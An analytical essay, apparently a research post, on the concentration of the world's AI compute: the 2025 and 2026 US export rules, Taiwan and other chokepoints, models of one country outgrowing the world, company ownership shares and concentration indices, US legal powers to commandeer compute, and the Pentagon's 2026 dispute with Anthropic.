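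BIS expressed the quotas in "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), so the quotas convert easily into H100e.

| Buyer | Limit under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Companies based in 18 allied countries, for use there | None |
| Small buyers outside arms-embargoed countries | About 1,700 H100e a year without a licence |
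| All other licensed buyers in a country outside the allied group | About 50,000 H100e for the whole country from 2025 to 2027 |
| The same, if the country's government made security commitments | Up to about 100,000 H100e |
| A specially vetted company from outside the allied group | About 320,000 H100e in each approved country by 2027 |
| Buyers in China and other arms-embargoed countries | Licence normally refused |

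The basic national allowance was tiny by American standards. The Colossus 2 site alone has about thirty times as much.

The rule also applied to chips that had never been in the United States. A chip made abroad came under American jurisdiction if the factory used certain American technology, or if a major part of the factory was itself a product of that technology. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* interprets the whole framework as an attempt to use American and allied dominance in chips as "a point of leverage" over where and how organisations develop AI.

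### Half of each company's compute at home

Some American companies would have had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. The rule let a company apply to become a "universal validated end user", which allowed it to build data centres in most of the world without a separate licence for each shipment. An American company with this status could place no more than 50 per cent of its AI computing power outside the United States, no more than 25 per cent outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, reads the 50 per cent requirement the same way.

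For a company with 5 million H100e, roughly Google's holdings, that meant keeping at least 2.5 million in the United States. It could have put up to 350,000 in India, for example, and up to 1.25 million in all such countries together. The limits applied to chips that a company owned, so they would hardly have affected OpenAI, which rented nearly all the chips it used.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the rule, gives the purpose. The administration wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" but did not want to "offshore this critical technology". It presented the special status as a way to let trusted companies expand abroad while "keeping frontier training at home". The fact sheet mentions the 7 per cent limit and not the 50 per cent one, but the reason plainly applies to both.

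This requirement would have kept a majority of each company's fleet in the United States, but it would not have guaranteed the country a majority of the world's compute by location. With American companies owning 79 per cent of the world's compute, if every American owner had obtained the status and moved as much compute abroad as the rule allowed, only about 40 per cent of the world total would have been both American-owned and in the United States. The requirement is therefore no evidence that officials saw half of world compute as a threshold, though it is good evidence that they cared where the chips were.

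### Non-enforcement and the 2026 rule

BIS (2025) gave companies 120 days to comply, until mid-May 2025. Just before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though the text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

Washington announced national chip quotas for most of the world and set them aside four months later, without needing any other country's consent either time. The episode showed the affected countries how much depended on American officials changing their minds, so the reversal should not be read as a sign that the gatekeeper is weak.

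BIS filed the replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule formally rescinds the 2025 one. It restores the earlier licence requirements for groups of countries the United States considers risky, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because chips sent there could end up in China.

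Shipments to American-headquartered companies in those five countries are exempt from licensing if the exporter reports them. An American cloud company can therefore import chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Over time, that favours American ownership of compute in the region. Shares in two Malaysian data-centre builders fell by nearly 20 per cent the day after the announcement, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*, citing The Edge Malaysia.

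The second part of the rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The limit is about 750 H100s' worth, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Recommendation systems for online shops and social media don't count. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, and those that don't get one risk restrictions on future exports to them.

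The hypothetical data centre outside Kuala Lumpur, which rents 100,000 H100s to a Chinese firm, is more than 130 times over this limit. Its American owner could import chips without a Malaysian licence but would still need a licence to keep serving the Chinese firm. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* explains that the exemption for American companies covers only the country requirement. Washington can't switch off chips already in Malaysia, but it can threaten to withhold new ones. That threat is serious because more than half of the industry's stock is less than a year old.

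The American government doesn't always act as one, either. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the drafting. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also said that four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, the Singaporean company accused of diverting chips, while the Commerce Department had not done so. These disagreements make American policy harder to predict, but they don't give a refused buyer anyone else to apply to.

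### Taiwan and the other chokepoints

One objection is that the United States can't make most of these chips and depends on TSMC in Taiwan. Three companies dominate memory production, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), and two of them, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, come from ASML in the Netherlands.

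The US Commerce Secretary found that the country lacked the capacity to make enough chips and some of the equipment for them, and so depended on foreign sources (Federal Register, 2026). TSMC has one factory running in Arizona and plans five more, but CNAS estimates that a new factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer.

Foreign suppliers already limit what American companies can do. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more production capacity, and Google reportedly missed its 2026 production targets because it couldn't get enough capacity either. TSMC was acting out of commercial caution rather than following Taiwanese policy, but it is hard to argue that the United States alone controls access to AI compute when its largest chip designer can't get all the chips it wants.

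But stopping supplies is easier than opening an alternative route. For Taiwan to supply a buyer that Washington had refused, TSMC would have to break American export rules and risk its access to American equipment. Most of the AI chips it makes are American designs, so it has no comparable foreign product to sell instead. The November rule also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that an unapproved designer's advanced chips fall outside the controls.

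The effect of a Taiwanese chip cutoff on the American majority depends on who is cut off. If TSMC stopped producing advanced chips for everyone, the world's stock would almost stop growing and the American share would stay roughly where it is. If TSMC kept up production and refused only American buyers, an American share of 74 per cent could fall to about 30 per cent within a year. This would end the majority, but TSMC would have to find other customers, and other designs, for nearly everything it now makes for American companies.

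CNAS argues that the shortage strengthens Washington's position. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce, so a buyer that loses its American licence will not find spare capacity elsewhere. That seems right for buyers, but the shortage also strengthens TSMC, whose decisions about capacity now affect every American AI company.

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths and other critical minerals, and much more reason than Taiwan to use it against the United States. Miller reports in *The chip war's next battleground* that the US and Chinese governments are probing each other's supply chains for weaknesses. Their trade truce expires in January 2027, and the November summit in Shenzhen ended without an extension.

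So the United States is one of several gatekeepers, and the claim in the fourth step needs to be weaker. The weaker claim is that countries other than China would find it very difficult to build a large stock of advanced AI compute over American objections. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and perhaps China could also slow the United States down, but none of them can readily supply countries that the United States refuses to supply.

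### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Being able to refuse chips to others would matter far more if a lead in AI tended to widen. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay he describes as speculative, Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could come to produce over 99 per cent of the world's output without attacking anyone.

Economies have mostly grown exponentially, and if two of them grow at the same exponential rate, their relative size never changes. Davidson supposes that advanced AI automates both mental and physical work. Output could then pay for more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He illustrates this with:

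*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. The formula eventually gives infinite output, which no real economy could reach, so it is useful only for the period before that.

Suppose one country starts with 60 per cent of world output, and all the others trade freely enough to grow as a single economy with the remaining 40 per cent. The leader's share then changes as follows.

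| Part of the time until the formula breaks down | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|
| Start | 60% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 99% | 98% |

If the leader had started with 40 per cent, the other countries would have outgrown it. In this model, half is a dividing line, and the size of the initial lead affects only how long the process takes. But the threshold is half of world output, and the United States produces about a quarter.

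Davidson finds it quite plausible that AI could raise the American share of world output above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar change would give the United States about 70 per cent. He presumably applies the increase to the ratio of American to foreign output, since a share of a quarter can't grow eightfold. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 per cent of world output.

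The step from a majority of compute to a majority of output is the weakest part of the argument for present purposes. AI systems still need factories, raw materials and, at first, human workers, and most of these are outside the United States. Davidson himself expects American AI systems to instruct workers in places such as Germany, where existing factories would build the new machines. The United States could therefore have 70 per cent of the world's AI compute but produce much less than half of the world's output.

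The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that countries behind the frontier can grow faster by copying inventions that someone else has already paid for, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Preventing this copying would take a large and well-coordinated government effort, and American companies would have strong reasons to undermine it by selling abroad. He thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. The November rule is at most a modest step in that direction. It targets China's access to chips, and BIS justifies it as a way to prevent evasion of existing controls.

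A country may not need half of the world's AI compute if its lead in AI is big enough. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argues that even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps only months. Once AI systems did the research, few humans would know anything worth leaking, and spies would have nobody to recruit. The commenter adds that the rest of the world would have to not attack the country or impose a very strong trade embargo, which is a lot to assume.

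Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. A company would be better coordinated than a country and less likely to give its technology away. But it would need more than half of the world's physical capital, which he puts at about $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion, it would have to double its capital every month for nine months to overtake everyone else, while persuading its government not to intervene. He considers this plausible but unlikely, and less likely than a country outgrowing the world.

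This supports treating the country as the unit. A government can prevent part of its economy from breaking away and restrict what all its companies sell abroad. But the United States would have to use those powers deliberately and on a large scale before its majority worked the way Davidson describes. By default, he expects competition among American companies to spread the technology.

### A democratic majority as a safeguard

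In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins et al. accept most of this account of American power but draw the opposite conclusion. They agree that a country hosting compute can tax it, regulate it and decide who may use it. They warn that a state relying on foreign data centres could lose access in a crisis, and that AI capabilities can't be stockpiled. Since somebody will have this power, they want democracies to have it.

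Phillips-Robins et al. worry mainly that advanced AI could help authoritarian governments stay in power. Such governments have needed skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and armies, which may turn against their rulers. AI could reduce the need for both and make surveillance cheaper. Phillips-Robins et al. also expect authoritarian states to handle dangerous AI badly, because officials who suppress dissent and avoid reporting bad news have caused disasters before, such as Chernobyl. A clear democratic lead would reduce the pressure on democracies to neglect safety to keep up.

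That is a good argument against a Chinese majority, but it does less to show that an American one is safe. If AI lets rulers govern without the cooperation of workers and soldiers, it could also help an elected government that wanted to stay in power. Phillips-Robins et al. recognise that AI may concentrate power in ways that weaken democratic accountability. US elections also protect Americans from their government much better than they protect Malaysians or Brazilians, who cannot vote in them.

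In any case, they recommend that a group of democracies hold the majority. They doubt that the United States can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, because electricity is limited and local opposition to data centres is growing. They propose that the United States share the work with allies in a loose network that pools sites, power and capital. More compute in allied countries would make it harder for Washington to cut those countries off, although the chips would still be largely American-designed and often American-owned.

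They also suggest that a country or bloc could gain leverage with as little as a single-digit share of world AI compute, if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. They compare this to the influence of oil exporters. If they are right, a country could gain power over others with far less than half of the world's AI compute.

Democracies could keep a majority even if the American share fell sharply. If the American share in the customs estimate fell from 72 to 45 per cent and new compute in Canada, Japan, Australia and Europe made up the difference, the United States would lose its national majority by location, but democracies would still have at least 72 per cent.

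## The view that a majority split among rival companies does not

The US government can stop foreign buyers from getting new chips, but the owners and renters of existing chips decide how to use them, and most are American companies competing with each other. The case for ignoring a national majority starts from this split. The threshold is half because one decision-maker with more than that could direct more AI workers than everyone else combined. If rival companies hold the compute, nobody can do that, however large the American total is.

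Suppose every AI chip ran an equally good model. Google, the largest owner, would have about a quarter of the world's AI workers, and the other American companies together would have more than twice as many as Google. If Google's management tried to use its AI workers to seize power, its competitors would have the means to resist and a lot to lose if they didn't. Nobody controls all of the American compute, so it can't be used in the way the majority threshold is meant to guard against.

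This argument fits well with 80,000 Hours' worry that leaders with enough AI labour might no longer need anyone's cooperation. With compute divided as it is, they would still need a lot of cooperation. Anyone who wanted to direct most of the world's AI compute would have to win over the management of several companies, and each company's board and staff could refuse.

### How many companies make a majority

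At the end of 2025, eight American companies owned about 79 per cent of the world's 20 million H100e. The figures for Google and Meta come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Those for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), a Network World report on Epoch AI's ownership data. That report puts Microsoft at just under 3.5 million and Oracle at just over 1 million, so the table uses 3.45 million and 1.05 million.

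| Owner | H100e | Share of world AI compute | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 24.9% | 620 |
| Microsoft | 3.45 million | 17.3% | 298 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 11.6% | 133 |
| Oracle | 1.05 million | 5.3% | 28 |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 550,000 | 2.8% | 8 |
| Tesla | 120,000 | 0.6% | less than 1 |

A simple measure of how widely the compute is spread is the smallest number of companies that together own more than half of it, which is three. Google and Microsoft have 42 per cent between them, so two are not enough. Adding Amazon brings the total to 55 per cent, and adding Meta instead brings it to 54.

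No other group of three would have a majority. The four hyperscalers other than Google have less than 47 per cent between them, and would need CoreWeave to reach about 51.

The estimate that it takes three companies to reach a majority is fairly robust. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for Google runs from 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e. Even at the top of that range, Google and Microsoft together would have less than half of the world total. Epoch AI has also given the five hyperscalers' combined share as about two-thirds, lower than its more precise figure of 71 per cent. If the lower figure is right and all five shares shrink in proportion, Google, Microsoft and Amazon would still have about 51 per cent.

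The same three companies took 67 per cent of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. That may be where Stead and Hobbs got their claim that the three control more than two-thirds of AI compute. But cloud spending also covers ordinary servers and storage, and it excludes chips that a company keeps for its own use, so it is a poor substitute for the 55 per cent.

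If chips are counted by designer, one company already has a majority, because Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Nvidia doesn't decide what its customers run, but it influences who gets the next chips, which resembles the power that the previous view attributes to Washington. Anyone who thinks control over access to chips is enough to give the United States a majority therefore has to explain why it doesn't give Nvidia one. The best answer is probably that Washington can overrule Nvidia, and that US export rules also apply to Google's and Amazon's chips.

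### Owning, renting and using

Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute but does not have all of it available. Its AI lab, Google DeepMind, used only about 1.58 million of the company's 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI gets from one number to the other in steps. It estimates that about 69 per cent of Google's chips were running, since servers take weeks or months to assemble and install. That leaves 3.42 million H100e. Google's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business. The researchers then estimate that DeepMind's work, including running its models for customers, took 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half:

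3.42 million × (0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57%) = about 1.6 million H100e

The 35 and 57 per cent figures are the weak part of the argument. Epoch AI acknowledges that they involve significant guesswork, and its estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e.

The rest of the non-cloud half went to other Google products, such as systems that choose advertisements. If those count as well, Google used about 2.3 million H100e itself and rented out most of the remaining third of its running chips. A company that rented out the same proportion would have to own about 74 per cent of the world's running compute to use half of the world's total itself.

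OpenAI, by contrast, owns very little of the compute it uses. It has disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 1.74 million H100e by assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales. As a check, Epoch divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million.

The estimate for Anthropic is less certain. It relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity it thought Anthropic had, and OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look small.

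The table below gives Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates for the five labs, which its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists as the developers with the most compute. The last column divides each lab's use by 16 million H100e, an estimate of the AI compute running worldwide at the time.

| Lab | H100e used, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
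| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |
| **All five** | **6.1 million** | | **38%** |

The estimate of 16 million comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which assumes that chips start running about three months after their sale. If they take six months, only about 12 million H100e were running, and OpenAI's share rises to almost 15 per cent. The five labs' combined share is then about 47 per cent, after allowing for Google and Meta also having fewer chips running for their labs. Without that allowance, it would be 51 per cent. So the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, though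 only slightly less if installation is slow.

No full breakdown of the other users exists. Epoch AI suggests that they include smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and operators of systems that recommend content, generate video or control robots. Many of those chips could run AI workers if their users had a reason to switch.

It is hard to say who controls a rented chip. The tenant chooses what runs on it, often under a contract lasting several years. The owner can decline to renew, or cut the tenant off early and face a lawsuit. Anthropic, for example, was probably renting 500,000 to 700,000 H100e from two Amazon sites at the end of 2025, roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the compute it used.

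The amount of compute a lab uses is the better measure of what it can do in ordinary times, but ownership better shows what a company could seize if it were willing to break its contracts. No company had close to half of the world's AI compute on either measure.

The status of some compute is even less certain. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers, which may have required up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. Epoch AI doesn't count this compute as OpenAI's, because OpenAI did not pay for it and, before 2026, booked only 20 per cent of the revenue. When cloud companies run Anthropic's models for their customers, Epoch AI does count the compute as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for it and books all the revenue.

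The companies became more dependent on each other in 2026. Since May, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has rented its first large data centre in Memphis, with about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic. SpaceX also agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips from October, probably equivalent to another 280,000 H100e. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, already rents compute to another rival.

### The concentration index

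Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the percentage shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and ten equal companies score 1,000. Because shares are squared, a company with 40 per cent adds sixteen times as much to the score as one with 10 per cent.

The index for AI compute is very high when countries are the units. The United States has 72 per cent in the customs estimate and contributes 5,184 points, while China's 10 per cent contributes 100. The remaining 18 per cent adds at most 324 points, if one country has all of it. The total is between about 5,280 and 5,610.

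The squared company shares in the ownership table add up to about 1,260. Chinese companies would add about 27 points even if they were all one company. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, and if none of the other owners is larger than CoreWeave, their 16 per cent adds fewer than 70 points. The index by company is therefore between 1,260 and 1,360.

In the merger guidelines that they issued in 2023, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The ownership of AI compute is well below that line when companies are the units, and about three times as high as the line when countries are. (The previous guidelines, from 2010, drew the line at 2,500, which would not change either result.)

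The comparison is of limited help because the choice of index depends on whether American companies act independently (the first index) or answer to one government (the second), and the arithmetic can't settle that. The guidelines are also meant for markets in which a few sellers could raise prices, and nobody has established that a company able to overcharge for compute could use compute to take over a country.

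A single company can push the index past competition law's threshold of 1,800 with well under half of the world's AI compute. A 43 per cent share would be enough by itself, even if every other owner were tiny.

### A sign that has been there for years

Another objection to using the national majority as a warning is that people cannot judge whether danger is near from a sign that is always present.

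The United States has had majorities of this kind before. In the mid-2000s, about 60 per cent of the machines on the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers, were American. In the Pilz team's data on AI clusters, the American share was already about 70 per cent at the start of 2019. Neither majority led to anything resembling the disempowerment of the rest of the world.

Probability theory makes the point more precise. The odds of danger after seeing a sign are:

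odds before × (chance of the sign if there is danger ÷ chance of the sign if there is none)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of danger in a given year is 2 per cent, and that a national majority is present in every dangerous year and in 95 per cent of safe ones. Seeing a national majority would then raise the chance of danger to only 2.1 per cent. If a single-actor majority is present in half of dangerous years and in 1 per cent of safe ones, seeing it would raise the chance to about 50 per cent.

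The historical part of this argument is weaker than the mathematical part. The supercomputers of 2006 did scientific calculations and couldn't have replaced an office worker, so owning most of them gave nobody an AI workforce. Even the AI clusters of 2019 ran systems far less capable than those of 2026. A majority of compute may have been harmless in the past because compute couldn't yet do much. If so, its past harmlessness is little evidence that it will be harmless in the future.

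A single-actor majority also has two weaknesses as a warning. It has never happened, so nobody can estimate from experience how often it would come with danger. It might also come too late, because a company with half of the world's AI compute might already be too powerful for anyone to stop.

The smallest number of companies that together hold a majority would be a better measure to watch than either. It is now three, and a fall to two would be a warning while there was still time to act. The five hyperscalers' combined share is also worth watching because it has been rising.

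### Mergers, collusion and a single leader

An American majority of the world's AI compute that is split among rival companies doesn't show that any one of them is close to a majority of its own. But the American majority is still a precondition for the danger that a single American company will own more than half of the world's AI compute. As long as American companies together own less than half, none of them can own more than half alone.

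The national majority means that, for now, a company with a majority of the world's AI compute would almost certainly have to be American, so preventing one from emerging is mostly a task for American law. Some dangers don't depend on the national majority, though. An actor in another country could gain a majority, and Forethought's reasoning implies that a company with much better models could be dangerous with far less than half of the compute.

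Rivals could merge to form a majority. If Google and Microsoft merged, the combined company would have 42 per cent, and a second merger, with Amazon or Meta, would give it a majority. Merging two companies raises the index by twice the product of their shares, so the first merger would add about 860 points. The index would exceed 1,800 if Google bought Microsoft, Amazon or Meta. Under the 2023 guidelines, the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800. But they would first have to treat AI compute as a market, and a friendly government could decline to object.

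A series of such mergers seems unlikely. Actual deals have been much smaller, such as SpaceX's purchases of xAI and of Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. A government with the power to do so could also order the companies to combine their compute, even if they did not want to.

Three companies are few enough that they could collude without merging. Carmi Levy, an analyst quoted by Network World, warns of the hyperscalers' "ability to influence pricing, terms, and availability" for customers who have no alternative. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, but Epoch AI attributes the rise to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

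Agreeing on prices is also much easier than sharing command of an AI workforce. If three companies used their systems together to take power, each would have to trust the other two not to turn on it afterwards. A more realistic worry is that they might all refuse to rent chips to someone they wanted to keep out.

The most serious possibility is that the other companies fall behind. *Second Thoughts' From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that only five companies have been able to afford a leading model, and that three of them are getting little for their money. On this account, the race that matters is between OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither owns many chips, so the ownership table would hardly show it if one pulled ahead.

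The two companies together used about 18 per cent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which suggests their compute will grow about fourfold in the year. If the world's stock grows 2.5 to 3 times in that year, their share will rise to 24 to 29 per cent.

Epoch AI also gives a deliberately simple projection in which the two start with 20 per cent and grow a third faster than the world each year. They would pass half after a little more than three years, around the beginning of 2029, and reach about 80 per cent after five. One of them alone, starting with 10 per cent and growing at the same rate, would take more than five and a half years to reach half.

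The projection could easily fail. As the two companies took over everyone else's share, they could keep growing at that pace only if the world built data centres much faster. According to Epoch AI, spending would have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if spending grew that fast, two competing companies would hold most of the compute between them, and each would still have reason to fear the other.

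Better models could give one company the largest AI workforce much sooner. If a company uses a share *s* of the world's compute, it can match everyone else's AI workforce when its models need less compute per worker by a factor of:

(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

For OpenAI's 11 per cent, the factor is about eight. If its share rose to 17 per cent by the end of 2026, the upper end of what these growth rates imply, the factor would fall to about five. Those are large gaps between competitors that hire from the same pool of researchers and can study each other's products. But if AI systems began to do most of the research, and one company's systems did it much better, a gap of that size could open while that company's share of the world's chips hardly changed.

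## Whether Washington could bring the companies' compute under one command

Rivalry between American companies keeps any single actor from controlling most of the world's AI compute unless someone can give orders to all of them, and only the US government plausibly could. American companies own 79 per cent of that compute, so the government would need to command about 63 per cent of what they own to control half of the world total. It could most easily enforce its orders on American-owned chips in the United States. Those chips make up at least 62 per cent of the world total if foreign sovereign AI projects keep their chips at home, and the government would need about four-fifths of them to reach half.

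American law makes it much easier for a president to get computing ahead of other customers than to take over the machines. The closest thing to a test came in 2026, when the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) tried to dictate terms to one AI company. The company refused, and the department banned its products.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

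Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Section 101, reproduced in govinfo's *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives the president two powers to promote the national defence. He can require a company to accept a contract and perform it before all its other work. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he considers necessary.

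If the Pentagon placed a priority order with Microsoft for two million H100e of computing time, Microsoft would have to serve the Pentagon before OpenAI or any other customer. Microsoft would still own and run the machines, and it would charge the Pentagon for the time. An allocation order could go further by reserving whole data centres for defence work. Section 101(a) sets no maximum, so on an aggressive reading a president could claim most of the country's AI compute under this section alone. No president has tried anything like that with computing, so the courts have not had to rule on it.

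The section exempts employment contracts, however, so the government could claim chips but not the engineers who know how to train models on them. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without badly disrupting civilian supply. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats this finding as a condition for any use of the section, but the statute requires it only for control of the civilian market.

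If the government claimed most American AI compute, that would surely count as such control. Its lawyers could reply that the limit mentions only materials, whereas cloud computing is a service. In any case, the finding wouldn't be hard to make for chips, given the shortage.

Commerce Department regulations also let a supplier turn down a priority order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. An AI developer could argue that its restrictions on how customers use a model are terms of this kind, though the argument is untested.

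The Act originally let the government take property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Act still lets the government gather information, which would help it find out what compute there is to pool. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 order that made companies report their largest training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

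Congress keeps some control through the Act's expiry date. Most of the Act's powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), proposed moving the date to 11 December. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that a stopgap law running to the same day took effect in early September. That law very probably kept the extension, since Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration was still steering money to a gas pipeline under the Act in late October.

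The Act has lapsed before, most recently in the autumn of 2025. A lapse stops agencies from issuing new priority contracts. They could arguably still place new priority orders under some contracts awarded before the lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the Act by five years and restrict section 101 to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president could still meet that condition himself by declaring a national emergency or a natural disaster.

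Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may be the provision best suited to pooling the companies' compute. It lets the government arrange voluntary agreements among companies, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among the Act's permanent parts. Such agreements allow cooperation that might otherwise count as anti-competitive, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. The administration used Section 708 in June 2026 to bring munitions makers together, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could presumably share computing for a defence project in the same way, but any of them could decline to join.

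### Emergency powers and seizure

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad. He could, for example, cut off the foreign customers of American data centres or freeze foreign-owned chips. That would free some compute for other users, but it wouldn't let him direct what an American company runs on its own chips for its American customers. The act lets him confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part or helped.

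The Military Selective Service Act is more dangerous to the companies. It lets the president order "articles or materials" for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and it is unclear whether computing time or access to an AI model would count as either.

A president who acts without a statute is on weak legal ground. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to take property, but the government admitted that it hadn't met the conditions. The Act no longer contains that power, so a president who seized data centres now couldn't rely on it.

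The Court decided the steel case quickly, less than two months after the seizure, and returning a steel mill to its owner undoes most of the harm. But a government that held a data centre for two months could copy the AI models stored there, and no court could reliably get the copies back.

### Paying for compute and bargaining for it

The government would have to pay for priority orders with money from Congress. If an H100's worth of computing rents for $2 an hour (a round figure for illustration), renting half of the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025 would cost about $175 billion a year. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for all its Defense Production Act spending in the 2027 financial year. It sought a total budget of $1.5 trillion, so it might find the money, but Congress would almost certainly notice.

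Export licences let the government bargain with companies without a vote in Congress. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for licences. A future administration could ask cloud companies for computing time instead. It would have the most leverage over companies that want to sell or build abroad, though any company could refuse and go without the licence.

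### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and it had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the company refused to let the government use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the later appeal ruling.

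Amodei said in a public statement that the department had also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to make the company drop its restrictions. He pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

The department chose the label. Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work. The Defense Production Act would have been an awkward tool. It can give a customer priority for something a company sells, but it is much less clear that it can compel a company to train a product it doesn't sell.

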